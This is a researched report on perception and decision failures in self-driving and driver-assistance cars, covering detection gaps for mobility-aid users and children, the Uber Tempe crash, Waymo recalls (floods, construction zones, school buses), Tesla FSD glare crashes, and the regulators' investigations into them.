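Researchers are still building the datasets they need to measure whether detection is less reliable for people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal, has nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids, and the paper tests seven detection methods and three tracking methods on it. According to the paper, few public datasets separate these users from other pedestrians. A developer who relies on a dataset with one "pedestrian" label can't calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users, however many appear in the images.

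A self-driving system might recognise a wheelchair but still predict its path badly, because it learned from pedestrians who mostly stay on the pavement. In a response to the US Department of Transportation, the disability organisation PVA points out that wheelchair and scooter users often have to travel in the road where there is no usable pavement. PVA wants tests to cover how a vehicle brakes, turns and changes lanes around these users, as well as whether it detects them.

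*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyses the fairness of pedestrian detectors by pose and occlusion, differences that cut across these groups. Occlusion matters especially for children, because a parked car can hide them completely, but Li and colleagues left heavily hidden pedestrians out of their test.

### Do these results apply to commercial cars?

Li and colleagues tested detectors on single camera images, whereas a car receives a stream of images and may also have lidar and radar. Their study therefore doesn't support the broad conclusion in their first preprint that "existing autonomous driving systems" pose significantly higher risks to children and dark-skinned pedestrians. *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, an article about the study, adds that car makers don't disclose which pedestrian detection systems they use.

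A self-driving car takes a stream of images, so it has several chances to detect each person. Suppose its detector misses a child in 26% of single images. The chance of missing her in five images in a row would be about 0.1% if the misses were independent, but they are not, because a detector that misses a child in a dark coat against a hedge in one image is likely to miss her in the next. The true figure lies between 0.1% and 26%, and single-image tests can't show where in that range.

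Crash records measure safety more directly, but in less detail. Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Waymo's robotaxis had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads, in data covering more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. This is good evidence that the cars usually detect pedestrians in time. But the figure covers all pedestrians, so the result for children could be weaker.

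The best evidence that commercial systems can fail on particular kinds of pedestrian comes from track tests of driver assistance systems. These systems are much simpler than a robotaxi's, but far more cars have them.

### Reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 car models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Each car approached a crosswalk at night at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult-sized dummy crossed. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The researchers used three levels of street lighting, up to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

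The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, and the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88% of its 59. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs. The table gives the average speed reduction before impact for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure of 100% would mean the car always stopped in time.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
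|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips at any light level, although the strips help human drivers recognise a walking person. The other results were less consistent. The jacket made the Mazda brake harder on a dark road but less hard at 20 lux, and the Honda did worse with the white outfit when the researchers added light. Some of this may be chance, because there were at most three runs for each combination of crossing direction, outfit and lighting. Chance is a less likely explanation for the strips, because the result was the same for both cars at every light level.

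Nobody has established the cause. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of one human shape, and say that either the hardware is inadequate or the detection software is too brittle. A shortage of people in reflective clothing in the training data could explain the failures, but so could glare from the strips overwhelming the camera. Radar wasn't a reliable safeguard. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that performed badly had it.

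Kidd and Spivey also suggest that standard test dummies may lead manufacturers to design too narrowly. In the regular IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned IIHS's "advanced" rating for night-time performance in that test, one level below the Forester's "superior". If manufacturers tune their systems to one dummy in one outfit, the test has a coverage gap, and a good score is weak evidence that a car will detect a road worker in reflective gear.

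The strips in this experiment were on black clothing, while real road workers usually wear fluorescent colours. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, tested four newer car models with a dummy in high-visibility workwear. Each car made five runs at 40 km/h in each condition, and the table shows how many times it avoided the dummy at night.

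| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility workwear |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At night, the workwear made little difference across the four cars together, which avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 with workwear. But it made a large difference for the Honda, which gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs with workwear. By day, the Honda avoided the dummy every time in both outfits. The problem therefore seems to involve how the workwear looks in headlights, and the cause could be a gap in night-time training data or a limit of the sensor. AAA's results still show progress, since earlier versions of all four models hit the dummy in every night-time run in 2019.

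### Cruise's internal papers on children

In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported on internal safety papers from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, the papers said that Cruise's cars had trouble recognising children in certain scenarios and that the company didn't have enough data on those scenarios. The cars had had little exposure to small road users. After simulating one scenario, Cruise's staff wrote that they couldn't "rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child".

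Of the driving evidence here, this comes closest to a company identifying a gap in its own data for a group of people. But low exposure could mean either that the system had too few examples of children to learn from, or that the company had too few encounters with children to estimate how often its cars would hit one. More encounters would help with both problems, but only the first makes the car perform worse.

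Some reported problems came after detection. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* describes a test in which the software recognised a child-sized dummy but the car still hit it at 28 mph. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* quotes a safety assessment saying that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". A human driver who sees a child near the kerb slows down in case the child runs out. To do the same, a car has to classify the child as a child and be trained or programmed to treat children differently.

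According to extracts from The Intercept's article, Cruise ran fewer driverless cars in the daytime to avoid encountering children. This lowers the immediate risk but also means collecting even less data about children. Futurism, citing the same documents, reports that the cars got worse at identifying children while Cruise was trying to fix the problem, and that no child is known to have been hit.

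Cruise spokesperson Erik Moser told TheStreet that The Intercept was "misrepresenting" the company's practices and operations. NHTSA was already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians more generally. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), NHTSA asked for more information about allegations that the cars might not be appropriately cautious around pedestrians in the road.

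### The Waymo collision near a school

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based on video, she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Local police said she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

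Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the same car would have hit her with more than five times the energy under a human driver, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of speed. These are Waymo's own figures, however, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

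Federal investigators are asking whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph there at all, which Waymo's comparison also leaves out. In the document opening its investigation, PE26001, NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution in those surroundings, how Waymo's system is meant to behave near schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what it did after the impact. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one.

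Nothing published about the collision so far points to a gap in the training data. If Waymo's account is accurate, the perception system worked, and the remaining question is whether the car was driving too fast before the girl came into view. A system trained on too few examples of school drop-offs could in principle choose too high a speed, but so could one deliberately designed to drive at up to the posted limit. In March 2026, the NTSB said every aspect of the crash was still under investigation.

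## Which road situations have caught driving systems out?

Driving systems have failed when faced with a woman pushing a bicycle, a pickup truck under tow, gates, floodwater, closed freeway lanes and ordinary sun glare. No investigator or manufacturer has publicly shown that missing training data caused any of the failures below. Some resulted from the software's design or from limits on what the sensors could detect. For many of the others, the manufacturer has never stated the cause.

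### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first known pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 investigation report reconstructs the software's outputs in the last few seconds before the crash.

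| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between moving along the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
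| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that anything classed as "other" would stay where it was. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, so a system that had kept her last few positions could have predicted her path into the car's lane well before she got there.

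The software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 never classed her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber's design did not account for people who do that.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was programmed to wait one second before responding. Uber's engineers had added this delay because the system raised too many false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. When its radar first detected her, the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph, and firm braking from that speed can stop a car in less than 30 metres. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

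The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's weak safety assessment and poor supervision of its operators. The constant reclassification of the pedestrian could mean that Uber's training data had few examples of people walking bicycles at night, but the NTSB did not establish that. More examples might have made the classification more consistent, but they wouldn't have removed the one-second delay or made the software retain the pedestrian's earlier positions.

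### A towed pickup, a pole and some gates

Waymo issued its first recall after two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going after the first collision, and the second Waymo car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck were facing different directions. The company updated its cars by mid-January 2024 and in February recalled the earlier software, which had run on 444 vehicles.

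A coverage gap is a plausible cause. A system trained on ordinary traffic would predict that a pickup will move in the direction it faces, and few training examples would contradict that. But Waymo did not disclose how many towed vehicles its data contained, and a badly written rule about how vehicles move could have caused the same error. Either fault is serious because every car in the fleet runs the same software, so one unusual truck could cause any of them to crash, as the second collision shows.

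In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. In a recall report the next month, covering 672 vehicles, Waymo explained that the software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do, and that the car's map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Waymo corrected both. The missing edge was a gap in the map, which the car consults while driving, and not in its training data. The low score might have come from training data with too few poles standing level with the road, or from a poor choice by the engineers.

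Gates and chains caused more collisions than either of these. Manufacturers report defects to NHTSA on a standard form, the Part 573 report. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo entered "NR", meaning not reported, in the space for the cause. Its description of the defect attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, which is too broad to identify what failed. A chain across a driveway is thin and hard for sensors to detect, but a car might also detect it and misjudge whether it could pass.

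NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone. Waymo wrote that its safety staff had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement, and that software released on November 7, 2024 made the collisions much less likely. The last collision happened after that release but before every car had the update, so it isn't clear whether the car involved was running the new software. The formal recall followed in May 2025, several months after the whole fleet had the fix.

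### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, which TTNews reported was in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, though the report describes only this one event. Recall totals for self-driving cars count every vehicle running the software, so they don't measure how often it failed.

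Waymo left the space for the cause blank, but perception seems to have worked here, at least in part. The company also knew about the hazard, because flooded roads were already among the categories of difficult driving it had used to sort its driving logs. The more likely weakness is in how the car decided to respond. Cameras and lidar detect the surface of water much better than its depth, and most wet patches on a road are harmless. Stopping on a fast road also risks a crash from behind. Engineers have to decide how certain the car must be before it stops, and Waymo's may have required too much certainty on fast roads. Examples of deep floods could have helped them choose the right level.

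As a first remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' scope of operation, in effect their ODD. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Such a restriction can take effect within hours, long before engineers could write and test new software, but it protects passengers only as well as Waymo can predict floods. Because the remedy did not change how a car responds to water, a car that met an unexpected flood would, as described in the report, still tend to slow down and keep going.

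Waymo wrote in May that it was developing a final remedy. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo has since completed the remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks have been a harder problem to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the first failures, which happened in Phoenix. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to help its cars recognize closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again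 and in June recalled the 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips.

The company says its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. A car that fails to recognise a closure may well have been trained on too few closures of that kind. But if a car recognises the cones and crosses the line anyway to keep clear of a slow truck, it has ranked the two dangers in the wrong order, and more pictures of cones wouldn't necessarily help. Waymo left the cause blank on this form too, and its "and/or" makes it impossible to tell how many of the 13 cars had which problem.

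Waymo again used a restriction as the interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). It suspended all freeway driving, whereas the flood restriction had applied only in certain weather. This time a software fix came quickly. Waymo began installing it on June 16, resumed freeway trips on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might already be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone, and changed its operations to identify planned roadworks beforehand.

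Waymo cars continued to have incidents in closed freeway lanes, with eight more between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

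California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV found that Waymo's earlier corrections had not solved the problem. Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*.

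A new recall, 26E086, followed later in November and covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now the cars stay off freeways, except for tests with a trained specialist at the wheel.

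Waymo's June fix was incomplete, as the cars had 11 incidents in about six weeks in the autumn, after 13 in the spring. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because the fleet grew over the summer and nobody has published how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. The public record fits two explanations for the autumn incidents. Closures may belong to the long tail, since crews can close a lane with cones, signs, parked trucks or a moving line of police cars, and a fix built on one arrangement may not carry over to the next. Or the software may still give closures too little weight.

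### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, over how its cars behave at intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall was prompted by a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the cars by November 6, before it filed the recall.

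If the car set off because it could no longer see the officer, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also had the right information and then dropped it. A human driver told to wait by an officer keeps waiting when a bus passes between them. A system might fail to learn this if its training data has too few examples of an officer's signal being interrupted, but engineers could also program it as a rule. Waymo has not said publicly which kind of fix it used.

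### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system despite its name, so its safety depends on the driver knowing when to take over. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into four crashes in which cars using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

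In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also developed software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver in time to take over. If the software fails, the car keeps driving with poor vision and the driver doesn't know that anything is wrong.

By March 2026 NHTSA had found nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The true total may be higher still, because Tesla described gaps in its crash records.

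Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Sensor limits are part of the explanation, since no amount of training lets a camera see through thick dust. But a system can learn to detect when its view is poor, and training data could matter a great deal for this. A detector trained on few scenes with fog or glare might classify a washed-out image as a clear, empty road. It might also detect the poor view but warn too late because engineers set a high threshold to limit false alarms.

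NHTSA has upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which can lead it to seek a recall. Its letter to Tesla of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, is the most direct attempt in any of these cases to find out whether data was missing. The agency asked how large the training, validation and test datasets were for two versions of the detection software, and how many examples in each showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the dates when Tesla expanded the datasets, ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the system, and counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms at the chosen threshold.

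In the letter, NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A driver could miss a less noticeable warning even when the detector works.

The letter also quotes Tesla's public claim that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or roughly 200 million miles a day. Tesla inferred from this that FSD can react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare", and NHTSA asked whether this was accurate. Mileage alone can't establish that it is, and glare is not a rare condition.

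Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026, but it is unclear whether the company supplied the counts. The July letter includes no finding on the cause.

### How many of these are proven data gaps?

None of the nine cases is a proven data gap. The table sorts them by the best-supported kind of cause.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe (2018) | Software discarded past positions and had no provision for crossing away from a crosswalk; operator not watching | Design and supervision |
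| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | Low damage score and no hard edge on the map | Design or data, plus a map gap |
| Waymo, flooded road (2026) | Car detected water, slowed and went on | Probably design; officially unstated |
| Waymo, hidden officer (2026) | Car lost sight of an officer directing it | Probably blocked view and design |
| Tesla, glare, fog and dust (2023 onwards) | Cameras impaired; warnings late or absent | Limited sensing; NHTSA is examining data and design |
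| Waymo, towed pickup (2023) | Wrong prediction of movement | Unstated; data gap plausible |
| Waymo, gates and chains (2022–2024) | Poor detection or poor response | Unstated |
| Waymo, construction zones (spring 2026) | Closure missed, or ranked below other hazards | Unstated; data gap plausible for missed signs |
| Waymo, closed lanes (autumn 2026) | Cars entered closed lanes and carried on | Unstated |

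Zero out of nine is weak evidence that data gaps are rare, because a manufacturer can file a recall without revealing anything about its training data. Waymo gave no cause on its forms for the gates, the flood and the spring construction zones. A successful software update doesn't show whether a data gap was to blame either, because "improved recognition" could mean more training examples, better labels, a different threshold or a new rule.

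Proving that a gap in the training data caused a failure would require a count of the relevant examples and a test showing that adding more of them, with everything else unchanged, eliminates the failure. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the counts. For updates meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, it has also asked whether Tesla changed a threshold, expanded a dataset or improved the labels, and how error rates changed.

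## Why did Waymo cars keep passing stopped school buses?

Waymo says a software change made its cars act as if they were blocking a stopped school bus, so they drove on to get out of its way. A car with this fault can still recognise a school bus, so adding more pictures of buses to the training data wouldn't necessarily fix it. Waymo's explanation probably holds for some of the incidents, but it doesn't account for cars that never stopped or for incidents before the change. NHTSA also says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing its fix. Nobody has publicly established what caused those.

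### From the Atlanta video to the recall query

A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on or off. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video, and on October 17 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it highly likely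 that there had been similar incidents before.

The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), has cameras on its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that they recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19 and November 14. In a November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers wrote that the cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. In one case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon bus hours, but Waymo refused.

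The company was already installing a fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in these incidents in October, and the company updated the cars' software between November 5 and 17. On November 24, NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause service and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On December 10, Waymo filed a recall of the earlier software, which had run on 3,067 vehicles.

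Five of Austin's 19 incidents came after November 5, when Waymo told the district that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates weren't working, but those five incidents are weak evidence of this, because the last was on November 14 and some cars didn't have the update until November 17. Later incidents are stronger evidence. On December 1, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. On December 19, Blad reports, another drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus.

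More passes followed on January 12 and 14, 2026. The NTSB opened its own investigation, HWY26FH007, on January 23. By March 9 the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets, all paid on time, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The NTSB later added a pass on March 25 to its investigation, as Talk 1370 reported.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. In a recall query, the agency examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. Opening one doesn't mean the agency has found the remedy inadequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the incidents that occurred after the fix.

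### Making way for a bus that isn't moving

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This is sensible when, for example, a city bus is trying to pull out from the kerb and a Waymo car is in its way. To stay out of the way, the software has to predict what the bus will do.

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. According to the recall report, a car with this software could yield correctly to a stopped school bus, then wrongly determine that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The software prioritized moving out of the way over waiting for the stop arm to fold back, so the car set off again.

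The fix changed that priority, so a car is now supposed to stay still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, even when it would otherwise make way. In its description of the fix, Waymo doesn't mention correcting the mistaken prediction. It does mention unspecified "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so it may already have known of more than one problem.

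A simpler explanation than missing data is that an update broke something that had worked. Waymo says the earlier software didn't behave this way, and its fleet meets thousands of school buses a week, according to its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña. Missing data could still be part of the cause, since a prediction model trained on too few stopped school buses might well misjudge what one is about to do. Waymo left the space for the cause blank on this recall form too.

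### Incidents that don't fit

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, rejects Waymo's account. Waymo describes a car that slows or stops and then moves off, but Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stops or even slows. He adds that the cars that did stop generally weren't making way for the bus when they moved off. The bus didn't need a clear road at that point, since it wouldn't leave until its door had closed and its lights were off.

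Other people who reviewed the Austin videos describe a similar mixture. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, some cars didn't stop, some stopped for a few seconds, then went round the bus, and some passed the first of the bus's two stop arms, then stopped abruptly beside the bus. In School Transportation News's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, says that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign and that some don't stop at all.

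A few of these cars may have slowed down before they came into the bus camera's view. An abrupt stop halfway along the bus, however, suggests that the car recognized the bus or its signals late. Too few training examples of some type of bus or light could cause this, but so could a blocked view, and it's impossible to tell from the videos which it was.

The dates also cast doubt on Waymo's account. Waymo says the August 20 release introduced the fault and that the first known case was on September 22. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta since May 2025, and Austin's count starts on August 19. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14. Austin and Atlanta had recorded a combined 25 incidents by November 14, so Waymo's figure leaves out about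 half, though some of those may not have led to a citation. The recall report itself refers to "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies a lower rate before the new software that the report doesn't explain.

Waymo explained the Atlanta video differently. It told the Austin station KXAN that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. The claim about visibility is plausible, since the car approached from the right and a stop arm is on the left. But NHTSA noted that children were getting off on the car's side of the bus, and that a crossing arm was out at the front. A careful human driver would have taken either as a reason to wait. The first case in the recall report has the same date as the Atlanta incident, but the report gives no city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, so it isn't clear whether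 they are the same event.

Published counts of the incidents differ, mostly because they date from different months.

| Source | Date of count | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin ISD | November 20, 2025 | 19 | not given |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | December 2025 | 19 | 6 |
| School Transportation News | Mid-January 2026 | 24 | not given |
| Blad | January 29, 2026 | 23 | 9 |
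| The Texas Tribune | March 9, 2026 | 25 | not given |
| Claims Journal | November 9, 2026 | 19 | 6 |

The last row repeats the pre-recall totals, which were almost a year old by then. NHTSA's summary of the recall query lists eight citations from Austin but withholds the overall total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

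These public counts show 25 incidents by mid-November 2025 and about ten reported since, the reverse of the pattern NHTSA describes. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for every incident the company knew of, including those that drew no ticket, so the agency probably has many later cases that neither school district reported. It could also have left out some early ones.

### A remote worker's "No"

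The immediate cause of the best-documented incident was instead a remote worker's wrong answer. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus was stopped on a five-lane road in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

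The fault that Waymo described in its recall doesn't seem to have contributed here. The car stopped and, as far as the account shows, waited for the worker's answer. The worker made the final mistake. But the system had to ask about a bus that had its signals on in good light, which suggests that it couldn't classify those signals confidently enough by itself. A shortage of training examples is one possible reason. It is also unclear what the worker could see. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause.

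Six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 3, 2025), NHTSA had asked what part remote assistance plays around stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or a remote worker uses to decide that a car may proceed. It is unclear how many of the other incidents involved a remote worker.

### Are the cars worse than human drivers?

Waymo has mostly answered its critics by comparing its cars with human drivers. In December 2025, it said it believed the November update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January, Peña said he was confident that the cars' safety around school buses was "superior to human drivers". The company also points out that none of these incidents led to a collision and cites its low overall rate of pedestrian injuries.

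Human drivers also pass many stopped school buses. Koopman quotes an Austin school police official who put the total at more than 7,000 violations, 24 of them by Waymo vehicles. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were ordinary passenger vehicles.

Koopman compares violations per car. He puts the Waymo fleet in Austin at 200 cars, so 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 for human drivers. This is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi drives for much more of the day than a private car. Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week in total. Divided among the 2,000 to 3,000 cars in NHTSA's documents, that is about 650 to 1,000 miles per car, while a typical private car in the US covers perhaps 250 miles a week. Per mile, Waymo's violation rate is about three to five times the rate for human drivers.

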